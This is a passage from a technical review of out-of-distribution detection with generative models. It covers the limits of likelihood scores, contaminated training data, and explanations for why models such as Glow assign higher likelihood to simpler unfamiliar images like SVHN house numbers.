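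The main objection is that few current systems learn from entirely unlabeled data. Image generators and editors learn from captioned pictures. Developers fine-tune chat models on instructions with example replies, and human raters then compare the models' answers. Captions, instructions and ratings are all labels of a kind, and they contain much of the information that class names give a classifier.

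Captions and replies to instructions do not supply the closed set of classes that standard classifier-based scores need. Two photographs of the same dog may have different captions, and most instructions have many acceptable replies.

Preference ratings offer a closed choice, since the rater usually picks the better of two answers. But a model trained on them can be unsure which answer people would prefer even when the request is ordinary. As with an ordinary classifier, its confidence is about the choice between options, not whether the input is familiar.

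An engineer can still construct classes for unlabeled data. A model trained to match images with captions can compare a picture with any list of class names, and a company can sort customers' requests by purpose. CLINC150, one of the text benchmarks that Barkley and colleagues use, consists of requests sorted by intent. Building such a list may be worthwhile for a banking assistant with a few dozen known tasks, but any list for a general assistant or image editor would leave out many legitimate uses, which the detector would flag as unfamiliar.

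The second premise therefore holds for general-purpose systems but is weaker for systems with a narrow task. It also rules out less than the argument needs. Without a list of classes, a detector can't use scores that depend on classes, but it can still measure distances between features, which doesn't require a likelihood from the deployed model.

### Estimating probability from unlabeled data

A generative model can assign a probability or density to an input without class labels, but that number may not be a good estimate for unfamiliar inputs. Xiao and colleagues reason that maximizing likelihood brings the model's distribution close to the true one, so OOD inputs should receive low likelihoods. They define an OOD input as one with low density under the true distribution. Under that definition, the conclusion must hold for a perfect model, but it can fail if OOD means coming from a different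 source, as in the example of the numbers clustered near zero.

Real models are also imperfect, and the training objective only weakly limits their errors outside the training data. For example, a model could give 99% of its probability to a perfect copy of the training distribution and 1% to pictures of house numbers. Its average loss on training images would be at most 0.0145 bits per image higher than a perfect model's, or about five millionths of a bit per dimension, which is too small to notice in practice. But if the pictures of house numbers occupy a small enough region, the model could assign them far higher density than it assigns to typical training images.

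*Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) similarly objects that anyone who distrusts a classifier's predictions on unfamiliar inputs should also distrust a generative model's likelihoods for them. Both kinds of model use similar neural networks and usually learn a single set of parameters by maximizing likelihood. Many different generative models could fit the same training data but assign different likelihoods to other inputs.

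A partial reply is that even a perfect classifier's confidence would concern the choice among known classes, while a perfect density model would measure how common an input is. Density is therefore a better starting point in theory, but a trained network's density estimates may still be unreliable far from its training data, so their reliability has to be tested by experiment.

The last part of the third premise, that the deployed model may itself be the generative model, applies best to language models. A language model already computes the probability of text, so a detector can reuse that probability with little extra computation. But the distribution the model has learned may differ from the one the detector needs. A general language model may assign a poem high probability even though the poem would be out of place in a banking assistant built on that model. Fine-tuning on the assistant's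 work may not correct this, because developers often compute the training loss only on the replies, not on the users' messages.

Image editors fit the premise less well. An editor typically learns which edited pictures are likely given a source picture and an instruction:

p(edited picture | source picture, instruction)

This probability can indicate whether an edit is plausible for that source, but it does not give the probability of the source picture or the instruction, which are the inputs a detector has to check. Checking them with a likelihood requires either an additional generative model or an editor that also learned to model pictures without conditions.

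## What counts as out-of-distribution when there are no labels

The fourth premise of the argument is that a density estimate, or a score derived from it, separates OOD inputs from in-distribution ones. Whether it does depends on which inputs count as OOD. When the data has class labels, OOD usually means anything outside the known classes, but without labels it can only mean an input from any distribution other than the training distribution. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no detector can do well against all of these distributions.

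### Every score has blind spots

The paper's first proposition is that for any score, even one computed from a perfect model of the training source P, there is another source Q on which the detector does no better than chance.

The proof constructs such a Q by drawing an input from P and replacing it with another input that has the same score, favoring some of the inputs with that score over others. The replacements follow a new distribution, Q, but their scores have the same distribution as scores under P. Any threshold therefore flags the same share of inputs from P and Q, and the AUROC is 0.5.

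Suppose source P produces inputs A and B with probability 0.3 each, and C and D with probability 0.2 each. Source Q produces A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4. For both sources, 60% of inputs have a likelihood of 0.3 under P and 40% have a likelihood of 0.2, so likelihood under P can't be used to distinguish the sources, even though Q never produces B or D.

The construction requires some different inputs to share a score. Some images must, because there are 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ possible images of CIFAR-10's size but a 64-bit score has at most 2⁶⁴ values.

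A level set is the set of all inputs with the same likelihood. For two independent standard normal numbers, the level sets are circles around the origin. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath describe two sources that keep every point on its circle but use only part of the circle. One flips the sign of the second number whenever the two signs differ, which leaves two of the four quadrants empty. The other moves every point to the diagonal where the two numbers are equal. For example, the point (0.6, −0.8) becomes (0.6, 0.8) under the first source and about (0.71, 0.71) under the second. All three points are at distance 1 from the origin and have a density of about 0.097. Any score computed from the likelihood alone does no better than chance at detecting either source.

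A score based on the difference between the two numbers would detect the diagonal source, because that difference is always zero there and almost never exactly zero under P. But this score would miss a source that adds 100 to both numbers, which the likelihood would easily detect.

The proof uses sources designed to defeat a known score, and the proposition does not imply that house numbers or selfies behave like them. But it does mean that one detector can't be called better than another in general without specifying which OOD inputs matter. The proposition also applies only to detectors that judge one input at a time. A monitor could easily detect the pattern by examining a thousand points from the diagonal source together, but a system that must accept or reject each request as it arrives can't wait to collect that many.

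### Overlapping sources

The second proposition is that every detector has some chance of error if Q sometimes produces inputs within the support of P, which is roughly the set of inputs P can produce. Whichever way the detector classifies an input that could have come from either P or Q, it will sometimes be wrong.

This is slightly wrong, because the densities must overlap, not just the supports. The diagonal source lies entirely within the support of P, but checking whether the two numbers are equal detects it perfectly.

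When densities do overlap, a perfect model of the training data may not be the best detector. Li and colleagues explain why with Bayes' rule:

p(OOD | x) ∝ p(x | OOD) / p(x)

A generative model estimates only the denominator. Strictly, p(x) in this formula describes all incoming inputs, including OOD ones, while the model learns only the in-distribution density. Using that density in place of p(x) changes the probabilities but not the ranking of inputs, which depends on the same density ratio as in Bishop's framing. The model's density alone doesn't determine this ratio, because an input with a low in-distribution density may be even rarer among OOD inputs, and one with a high density may be more common among them.

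### A wrong model that detects better

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with single numbers. In-distribution inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true in-distribution density falls with distance from zero. Let X be an in-distribution input and Y an OOD one. The density ranks them correctly if Y² > X², which happens when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. These two quantities are independent and normal, each with mean 2 and variance 2, so each is positive with probability Φ(√2), or about 0.921, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The AUROC of the true density is therefore

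Φ(√2)² + (1 − Φ(√2))² ≈ 0.855

Now suppose the model wrongly places the mean at −1,000. Its density falls as x increases across all the inputs that occur, so it ranks inputs by how large they are. Its AUROC is the probability that Y > X, which is Φ(√2), or 0.921. No detector could do better, because the true density ratio, exp(2x − 2), also rises with x. Even if the model places the mean at only −1, its AUROC is 0.919.

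The wrong model does better only because its mean is shifted away from the OOD inputs. If the OOD inputs had a mean of −2 instead, the true density would still achieve an AUROC of 0.855, but the model with mean −1 would achieve 0.5 and the one with mean −1,000 would achieve 0.079. A better density model can therefore be a worse detector of a particular source, but that is no reason to prefer a worse model when the source is unknown.

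Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath found a similar effect with images. The true density of photographs is unknown, so they used samples from Glow, a normalizing flow pretrained on CIFAR-10, as the in-distribution data. This made the pretrained Glow the true model. They then briefly trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of those samples. The smaller model fitted new samples less well, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45 for the true model, but it detected CelebA faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96. The difference in AUROC is small and comes from a single pair of sources, but it can't be due to errors in the true model, because that model generated the in-distribution data.

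Li and colleagues tested three kinds of generative model on real photographs. The first was a Gaussian mixture, which models data as normally distributed clusters. They fitted one cluster per class to the features of an ImageNet classifier, which is the density model behind the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance. They then gradually replaced the measured covariance with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. As they did so, the model fitted ImageNet less and less well but got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD.

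The second experiment used RealNVP, another normalizing flow, in several sizes. The models were trained on CelebA and tested on detecting CIFAR-10 images. Those that assigned the lowest likelihood to new faces detected poorly, and a better fit raised the AUROC up to a point. Beyond that point, the AUROC fell as the fit improved.

The third used the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet. The OOD score was the model's denoising loss, which approximates the likelihood bound for diffusion models. The score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals but failed badly on photographs of textures. The model could often reconstruct noisy texture images accurately, even though it was not trained on a texture dataset.

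These experiments show that a better fit to the training data doesn't guarantee better detection. They cannot show that the true density would also fail to detect OOD inputs, because each model may be inaccurate far from its training data. Researchers disagree about the cause of such failures. It may be estimation error, or the OOD inputs may have high density under the true distribution but lie outside its typical set, the region that holds nearly all of its probability.

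### Assumptions that restore the task

One way to make the task solvable is to specify which OOD inputs are relevant. If this specifies a single distribution, a detector can use the ratio between the in-distribution and OOD densities. Zhang and Wischik argue that many proposed corrections to likelihood implicitly use this ratio, with a substitute for the unknown OOD density.

The specification also determines how much detail the model should capture. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If half the pictures show dogs, half show cats, and each animal's breeds are equally common, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. A model of breeds would then rank every dog as much more suspicious than every cat. A model that distinguishes only dogs from cats would be more useful for detecting other animals, but the unlabeled pictures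 don't show which level of detail the engineer needs.

The other way is to assume that the supports are disjoint, so that no OOD input could have come from the training source. A perfect density model would then assign zero density to every OOD input and positive density to every in-distribution one, giving an AUROC of 1. Changing coordinates would not affect this, because an input outside the support stays outside it. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath find the assumption reasonable for standard image tests, since nobody would expect a house number among CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles even in an unlimited sample, but they acknowledge that it can't be tested. It is less plausible for open-ended text, where an ordinary user and an unfamiliar source might send the same message.

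*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that even disjoint supports don't guarantee that a detector can learn the boundary from examples. For example, suppose that the training source produces every number between 0 and 1 except one, and the OOD source produces only that number. The supports are disjoint, but no finite sample reveals which number is missing. A detector that accepts the whole interval misses every OOD input, and one that accepts only numbers it has already seen rejects nearly every new in-distribution input.

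Stronger assumptions make learning possible. If a known minimum distance separates the two supports, a detector can accept any input within that distance of a training example. This detector never accepts an OOD input and, with enough data, rarely rejects an in-distribution one. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable when the supports are disjoint and the in-distribution density is smooth, with a known limit on how abruptly it can change. Their method for this case estimates the density and accepts inputs where the estimate is high enough, which formally justifies using a density threshold.

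These theoretical results are less encouraging in practice because an engineer rarely knows the minimum distance or the smoothness limit for photographs or text. The number of examples needed can also grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and Li (2024) likewise prove several impossibility theorems, then identify practical scenarios in which the theorems' conditions may not hold.

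### Unlabeled data that already contain outliers

So far, the training examples have all come from the source the detector is supposed to accept. Unlabeled collections often contain things their owners would want flagged, such as defective parts among photographs of good ones. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, write the contaminated source as a mixture:

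P_train = (1 − ε) P_normal + ε P_anomalous

Here ε is the contamination ratio, the share of anomalies in the data. Its median is 5% across the 57 anomaly-detection datasets in ADBench. A generative model trained on the mixture of normal data and anomalies learns the density of that mixture, not that of the normal data alone.

The harm this does depends on how the anomalies are distributed. Suppose normal inputs follow a standard normal distribution and 5% of the training data are anomalies. If the anomalies are spread evenly between −10 and 10, they add the same small amount to the density everywhere in that range and leave the ranking of inputs unchanged. If they cluster tightly around 5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mixture density at 5 is about 0.2. That is higher than the density at about a quarter of normal inputs, so a density threshold would flag many normal inputs before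 it flagged a typical anomaly.

Experiments show the same pattern. *IMPACT* (2026), which studies anomaly detection in time series with 2% to 10% contamination, reports that training on contaminated data leads detectors to accept test anomalies that resemble the contaminants. *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (2026) finds that several established image detectors often get much worse as contamination rises.

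*Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Livernoche, Zan and Rabbany, 2026) tested a detector on ADBench with clean and with contaminated training data. The detector estimates how steeply the log-density changes around an input and flags inputs where the slope is large. Training pushes the estimated slope toward zero at every training example, so the detector learns to treat contaminants as normal. The average area under the precision–recall curve (1 is perfect) was 0.627 with clean training data and 0.188 with contaminated data. Part of that gap could come from different shares of anomalies in the two tests, since the measure is sensitive to that share.

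Leaving suspicious examples out of training raised the measure from 0.188 to 0.343 and the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.70. An older statistical method, which fits a mean and covariance to the most compact part of the data, had a higher AUROC of 0.73. At each training step, a slowly updated copy of the model filtered out the 20% of examples with the steepest slopes. This filter assumes that less than 20% of the data are anomalies, and it can discard rare but legitimate examples.

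Many other remedies require the contamination ratio, which is usually unknown. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) proposes a cleaning step that doesn't require this ratio and uses how each example's measurements change during training. Patra and Ben Taieb instead correct a trained detector with evidence from outside sources, such as a model that matches images with text.

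If "in-distribution" means "from the same source as the training data", then defective parts in the training data are in-distribution, and a model that accepts them is correct. Calling them outliers requires either an assumption, such as that unwanted examples are rare and scattered, or information from outside the data.

### Models trained on much of the web

This difficulty is extreme for a model trained on much of the web. Its training data contain nearly every common kind of text and image, wanted or not, and outsiders usually can't inspect them. Few realistic inputs would be OOD under the strict definition, which requires an input to fall in a region where the training distribution has almost no probability.

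*OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, describes the boundary between in-distribution and OOD data as ill-defined for these models. If researchers choose a category of object as OOD, they cannot verify that the model has never encountered it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the problem by training a small language model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain essentially no typos, so text with typos is reliably OOD for that model. This makes OOD clearly defined in the experiment, but the model is far smaller than those in deployment.

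The alternative for a deployed model is to define familiarity relative to only part of its training data, such as the data from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, training their monitors on a restricted set that excludes certain known failures. They argue that models acquire most of their safety behavior in post-training, so a situation missing from that stage can cause failures even if similar text appeared earlier in training.

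The reference can also be defined by intended use, for example by using a sample of past customer requests for a banking assistant. Few bank customers ask for recipes, so a recipe request could be out-of-distribution under this definition even though post-training for a general assistant probably included recipes. A company that wants to keep its assistant on topic needs this definition, while one worried about unsafe replies may care more about whether a request resembles the post-training data.

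With either choice, the deployed model's own likelihood no longer measures the relevant kind of familiarity, so the detector needs a separate model or a correction. The choice also brings back some of the human judgment that label-free detection seemed to avoid, because a developer who selects reference data in effect labels every example "acceptable", even without sorting the examples into classes.

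The reference data can also go out of date. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the data a deployed language model receives depend partly on the model's own behavior. A user's next message responds to the model's last reply, and people bring new kinds of requests once they discover what an assistant does well. A detector fitted to requests from the first month may flag many ordinary ones a year later. Retraining it on recent traffic would reduce those false alarms, but would make any unwanted inputs in that traffic look normal unless someone removed them first.

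## Why generative models find some unfamiliar images more likely

For certain pairs of datasets, a generative model trained on one assigns higher raw likelihood to images from the other than to its training data. Two groups reported this in 2018, and researchers have since found it in most kinds of generative model they have tested. They disagree about the cause, which affects whether a more accurate model would solve the problem.

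### The 2018 experiments

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the normalizing flow Glow on CIFAR-10 and found that it assigned higher likelihood to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images. They had expected the opposite, because the model had never seen a house number. The CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the SVHN images 2.39, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model assigned a typical SVHN image a probability density roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

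SVHN's likelihoods were higher throughout the distribution, so the gap did not come from a few odd images. A Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST also gave MNIST digits higher likelihoods than its own test images, at 1.83 bits per dimension against 2.96 (fewer bits mean higher likelihood). A Glow trained on CelebA faces did the same with SVHN, and one trained on ImageNet did so with SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though the differences for the last two were modest. A VAE and the autoregressive model PixelCNN failed in the same way on the CIFAR-10/SVHN and Fashion-MNIST/MNIST pairs.

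In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) measured how this affects detection. When they used likelihood from a Glow model they had trained on CIFAR-10 to detect SVHN images, the AUROC was 0.075, far worse than guessing. The same model's AUROC was 0.756 for CelebA, 0.938 for shrunken ImageNet photographs and 1 for random noise.

Swapping the training and OOD datasets in a failing pair usually removes the problem. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on SVHN, CIFAR-10 images got lower likelihoods than SVHN images. Fashion-MNIST images likewise got lower likelihoods than MNIST images under a model trained on MNIST. In the pairs that fail, the OOD images tend to be visually simpler than the training images. At the extreme, the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave a plain gray square 0.59 bits per dimension, far below the average for any of the datasets, and gave random pixels 15.8.

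Nalisnick and colleagues also tested possible causes of the gap. It was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models hardly changed it. SVHN's higher log-likelihood under Glow came from the term for the change in volume, not from the density of the noise code. But when they built a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, SVHN still had the higher likelihood.

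### Newer models and brain recordings

Dauncey and colleagues repeated the experiment with Glow and a diffusion model, training each separately on four image datasets. The training dataset made surprisingly little difference to how the models ranked the four by likelihood. For the diffusion model, they used only the likelihood from the final denoising step, which is just part of the full likelihood. Kamkari and colleagues computed likelihoods for a diffusion model trained on Fashion-MNIST and also found higher values for MNIST than for Fashion-MNIST.

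Several recent image generators are based on rectified flows, which connect noise to data along nearly straight paths. In *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, Rao and Moyer (2026) trained a rectified flow on CIFAR-10 and found that it gave simple held-out images higher likelihoods than complex ones. Their examples all come from a single dataset, so they show the bias toward simple images but don't show that the model fails to detect images from another dataset.

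The clearest recent replication uses electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain, instead of images. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained a generative model on two-second EEG segments, then altered test segments to imitate equipment differences and processing mistakes. One alteration smoothed the signal by filtering out frequencies above 15 Hz. Likelihood detected the filtered segments with an AUROC of only 0.016, and 0.007 on recordings from a second hospital.

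Among the unaltered recordings, segments with completely flat channels had the highest likelihoods. A flat channel can indicate a disconnected electrode, so a detector that flags only low likelihoods could miss an obvious fault. But likelihood was good at detecting a change in the electrodes used as the voltage reference, with AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.95.

Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) suggest in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* that the failure on SVHN is the most visible part of a wider pattern. They sorted the CIFAR-10 test images by their density under several networks. Smooth, uncluttered images had the highest densities and busy, textured ones the lowest, and the order was similar for most of the networks. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.89 between a diffusion model and PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. Sorting the images by JPEG file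 size, smallest first, gave much the same order, with a correlation of 0.76 with the diffusion model and 0.90 with PixelCNN++.

The pattern also held for I-JEPA, which learns image features but does not generate images. Lu and colleagues computed its score from how strongly the features respond to small changes in the image, so the score may not be a true density. DINOv2, another feature network, did not follow the pattern on CIFAR-10 but did on larger ImageNet photographs.

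In their most extreme test, they trained networks on a single image, the one with the lowest density in the CIFAR-10 training set. The resulting iGPT, an autoregressive image model, ranked the test images in almost the same order as the fully trained version, with a correlation of about 0.95. For Glow the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.89. For PixelCNN++ it was only 0.13, apparently because the model had learned the colors and textures of its one training image too closely. At least for iGPT and Glow, the ranking is a poor guide to how common each kind of image was in the training data.

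### Variance and entropy

Nalisnick and colleagues' own explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's vary less, with variances between 11% and 21% lower in the three color channels. If Q is the OOD source and P the training source, and both have the same mean, the difference in average log-likelihood is approximately

E_Q[log p(x)] − E_P[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr(H (Σ_Q − Σ_P))

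Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the model's log-density at the mean, and Σ_Q and Σ_P are the covariance matrices of the two sources. For a standard normal model, H is minus the identity matrix, so the source with less total variance has the higher average log-likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues showed that the same holds for their constant-volume Glow under some simplifying assumptions. Reducing the contrast of images raised their likelihood, as this explanation predicts.

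Lu and colleagues tested this by adding very faint noise to the SVHN images. The noise raised the images' pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, but their likelihoods under Glow fell below those of CIFAR-10. Pixel variance therefore can't explain the original result.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the whole approximation is too coarse. However, the formula also includes covariances between pixels, and faint noise can change these considerably. Suppose that two neighboring pixels are so alike that their difference has a variance of 0.00002. Adding independent noise with a variance of 0.00004 to each pixel raises the variance of the difference to 0.0001, five times as much. A model fitted to such closely matched pixels would give the noisy image a much lower likelihood, even though neither pixel's own variance has noticeably changed.

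Entropy is a more general measure of variety that takes such relationships into account. For discrete data, it is the average number of bits that the best possible compressor would need per example. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, rearrange the definition of the KL divergence into an identity for the average log-likelihood of data from Q:

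E_Q[log p_model(x)] = −KL(Q ‖ p_model) − H(Q)

In this formula, H(Q) is the entropy of Q. The KL term should be large for OOD data, but a low entropy can outweigh it. Even a perfect model of P gives samples from Q a higher average log-likelihood than samples from P whenever KL(Q ‖ P) is smaller than H(P) − H(Q).

The 2018 results allow a rough estimate of the effects of unfamiliarity and image complexity. SVHN test images took 2.06 bits per dimension under a Glow trained on SVHN and 2.39 under one trained on CIFAR-10, so unfamiliarity added about 0.33 bits per dimension. With each dataset under its own model, CIFAR-10 took about 1.41 bits per dimension more than SVHN. This difference in complexity was over four times as large as the increase from unfamiliarity. These are estimates because neither Glow fits its dataset perfectly.

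Unfamiliar images can have a higher average log-likelihood even when the model ranks many individual pairs correctly, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also show when most individual comparisons fail. If the log-likelihood of a random unfamiliar image minus that of a random familiar one has a mean four times its standard deviation, the model gives the unfamiliar image the higher likelihood in at least 15 of every 16 comparisons.

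They acknowledge a problem with applying the argument to a perfect model. If CIFAR-10's source could never produce a house number, a perfect model would give house numbers a likelihood of zero, and the KL term would be infinite. Actual models give them a high likelihood, so an imperfect fit may be part of the explanation. The identity also does not explain why the KL term is so small, that is, why a model of animals and vehicles describes house numbers so well.

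### Features that all images share

One explanation is that a generative model mostly learns patterns common to images in general, such as that neighboring pixels usually have similar colors and edges usually continue. Kamkari and colleagues cite two 2020 papers, by Kirichenko and colleagues and by Schirrmeister and colleagues, which found that flows concentrate on fine local detail and correlations between pixels. OOD images that share these features get high likelihoods whatever they depict.

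The subject of an image has little effect on its likelihood. At 3.46 bits per dimension, encoding a CIFAR-10 image takes about 10,600 bits. Giving a perfect model the image's class, one of ten, would save at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, on average. Nearly all of the likelihood comes from details such as the exact color of every patch of fur and sky.

Choi and colleagues found that likelihood separated upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs from upright ones at about chance level, with an AUROC of 0.506. Turning a picture upside down changes its layout but leaves most of its local texture intact. A classifier-based detector reached 0.842 on the same test.

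The idea also fits the EEG results. Changing the reference electrodes disrupts the usual relationships between channels, so likelihood fell. Smoothing a recording makes each value easier to predict from its neighbors, so likelihood rose. Shared features alone would explain only why OOD images get about the same likelihood as the training images. On this account, OOD images get a higher likelihood because they are also simpler, so the learned regularities predict them more accurately.

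The contribution of the network's architecture is less clear. Kirichenko et al. and Schirrmeister et al. studied flows built from convolutions, which process small neighborhoods of pixels. In experiments by Lu et al., an untrained Glow ranked images somewhat like a trained one, with a correlation of 0.48. For iGPT the correlation was only 0.03, but the usual order appeared after training. Architecture may therefore explain part of the bias in Glow, while in iGPT the bias comes from training. Dauncey et al. mention several methods that try to separate the shared low-level part of the likelihood from the rest, including those of Schirrmeister et al. and Havtorn et al., which use the different levels of a model's internal codes.

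### The typical set

In high dimensions, the densest point of a distribution can be one that almost never occurs. Take 3,072 independent standard normal numbers, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image. The log-density of a point x is

log p(x) = constant − ½‖x‖²

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the center. Each number adds 1 to the squared distance on average, so a typical sample has a squared distance of about 3,072. Its log-density is therefore about 1,536 nats (natural-log units) lower than at the center, which makes the center e¹⁵³⁶ times as dense.

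Yet samples almost never fall near the center, because the region around it has so little volume. Their distance from the center is about 55.4 (the square root of 3,072), give or take 0.7. The chance of a sample landing within half that distance is less than 10⁻⁴²⁴. Nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell, which is the typical set in this example.

According to the typical-set explanation, house numbers are like the center of this shell. They have high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images but occupy such a small region that they never appear in the data. If this is right, likelihood would fail to detect them even with a perfect model.

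Choi and colleagues raised this possibility but also found evidence that it can't be the only cause. Glow converts images to codes that should resemble the normal sample above, so the codes of CIFAR-10 images should lie about 55.4 from the center, but the average distances for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA ranged from 42 to 54. When Choi and colleagues used distance from the expected shell as the OOD score, the AUROC was 0.744 for SVHN but only 0.229 for CelebA and 0.123 for shrunken ImageNet photographs.

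However, this does not test the explanation directly, because the likelihood depends on a volume term as well as the density of the codes, so an image can have a typical code and still have an unusual likelihood. In Lu and colleagues' Glow model, the ranking of images by likelihood had a correlation of 0.9975 with the volume term and only 0.588 with the density of the codes.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath object to the explanation's main assumption, that CIFAR-10's source could produce house numbers at all. They also argue that choosing the typical set is arbitrary, because other sets hold nearly all the probability too. In the normal example, a solid ball of radius 58 includes the center and contains more than 99.9% of the probability. The concentration of probability in the shell therefore does not by itself show that a detector should reject the center.

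The explanation is better supported as a description of the trained model's distribution than of the real one. Kamkari and colleagues trained a flow on Fashion-MNIST and found that the images it generated got notably lower likelihoods than OOD images did. The generated images come from the model's own distribution, so errors in learning the real data cannot account for this result. The model gives a high density to images that it practically never generates. It is still unknown whether the real distribution of clothing pictures also gives a high density to images that practically never occur in it.

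### Errors in the trained model

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think it does not. They assume that the real sources don't overlap, in which case any positive density for a house number is an error by the model. They also note that a model can make this error and still generate good images and assign high likelihood to held-out data.

The error can be far smaller than in the earlier example of a model that gave 1% of its probability to house numbers. Suppose that the misplaced share is δ and goes to a copy of the Glow trained on SVHN. This adds log₂(1/δ) bits to the cost of describing a house number with that Glow. The observed cost under the CIFAR-10 model was about 0.33 bits per dimension higher, or roughly 1,020 bits per image. A share of

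δ = 2⁻¹⁰²⁰

would therefore be enough to reproduce the result. To give house numbers merely the same average likelihood as CIFAR-10 images, a share of about 2⁻⁴³²⁰ would do.

The calculation shows that a mixture of this kind can fail even when it gives house numbers so little probability that it would never generate one in practice. A real Glow is not such a mixture. Some error is also unavoidable with standard flows, because they transform normally distributed noise, which has a positive density everywhere, and so give every possible image some density.

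If the model is simply wrong, we still need to explain why its errors favor simple images. If the errors were random, they would differ between separately trained models and averaging should cancel many of them, yet averaging five Glow models barely helped. A shortage of data doesn't seem to be the cause either, since Bomatter and Gouk found that likelihood got worse at detecting EEG recordings with the wrong sampling rate as they added training data. The errors must be systematic, which suggests that they come from what the networks learn about images and signals in general.

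### Dependence on coordinates

Density depends on the coordinates used to record the data. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1, so every value has the same density. If we record y = x² instead, the density of y is 1/(2√y). The point x = 0.1 becomes y = 0.01, with a density of 5, while x = 0.9 becomes y = 0.81, with a density of about 0.56. The two points are as likely to occur as before, but the density at the first is now about nine times the density at the second.

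Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, conclude that densities carry less meaning than researchers had assumed, even without estimation error or high dimension. Using densities to detect anomalies relies on strong assumptions that researchers usually leave unstated.

The effect can be large for images. Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and value, another standard way of recording color. The images looked the same, but their bits per dimension shifted by amounts ranging from 0.18 to 1.76. That range of 1.58 is larger than the original gap of 1.07 between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so whether a density threshold flags a photograph can depend on its color format. The test covered only CIFAR-10 images, so it doesn't show whether SVHN's house numbers would still be rated more likely overall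 in the new format.

Coordinate dependence is a good reason to distrust raw density, but it doesn't explain why densities over ordinary pixel values favor simple images, since a different choice of coordinates could favor any kind of image. It also doesn't apply to models that assign probabilities instead of densities. The PixelCNN in the 2018 experiments predicts discrete color values, and relabeling those values one for one would leave each image's probability unchanged, yet it still ranked SVHN above CIFAR-10.

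### High density in few dimensions

Kamkari and colleagues explain how a model can assign high density to images but almost no probability to the region around them. They use local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which one can move from a data point and stay among similar data. Points on a circle drawn on a page have a local intrinsic dimension of 1, although the page has two dimensions. Simple images have a lower intrinsic dimension than complex ones because there are fewer ways to vary them.

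They illustrate this with a model of three-dimensional data made of two normal distributions, one for in-distribution inputs and one for outliers, with centers far apart. The in-distribution part is a thin sheet, with a standard deviation of σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The outlier part is a thin thread, with a standard deviation of σ in one direction and ε in the other two. With σ = 1, ε = 0.001 and 1% of the probability on the outliers, the figures are:

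| | In-distribution sheet | Outlier thread |
|---|---|---|
| Share of probability | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Standard deviations | 1, 1, 0.001 | 0.001, 1, 0.001 |
| Local intrinsic dimension | 2 | 1 |
| Density at the center | 62.9 | 635 |
| Probability divided by density | 0.016 | 0.000016 |

The density at each center is the share of probability divided by (2π)^(3/2) times the product of the three standard deviations. The thread is about ten times as dense as the sheet, even though only one sample in a hundred comes from it. The last row is Kamkari and colleagues' informal measure of volume, which is a thousand times smaller for the thread than for the sheet.

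Unlike in the typical-set example, the difference in density is not limited to the centers. The density at a typical point on the thread is also about ten times that at a typical point on the sheet, because both points lie about the same number of standard deviations from their centers. If the layers are thinner, the thread can remain denser even with a smaller share of outliers. For example, if ε is a billionth and the outliers' share is a millionth, the thread is about a thousand times as dense as the sheet. Images can differ by many more dimensions than one, and each missing dimension multiplies the possible density by another σ/ε.

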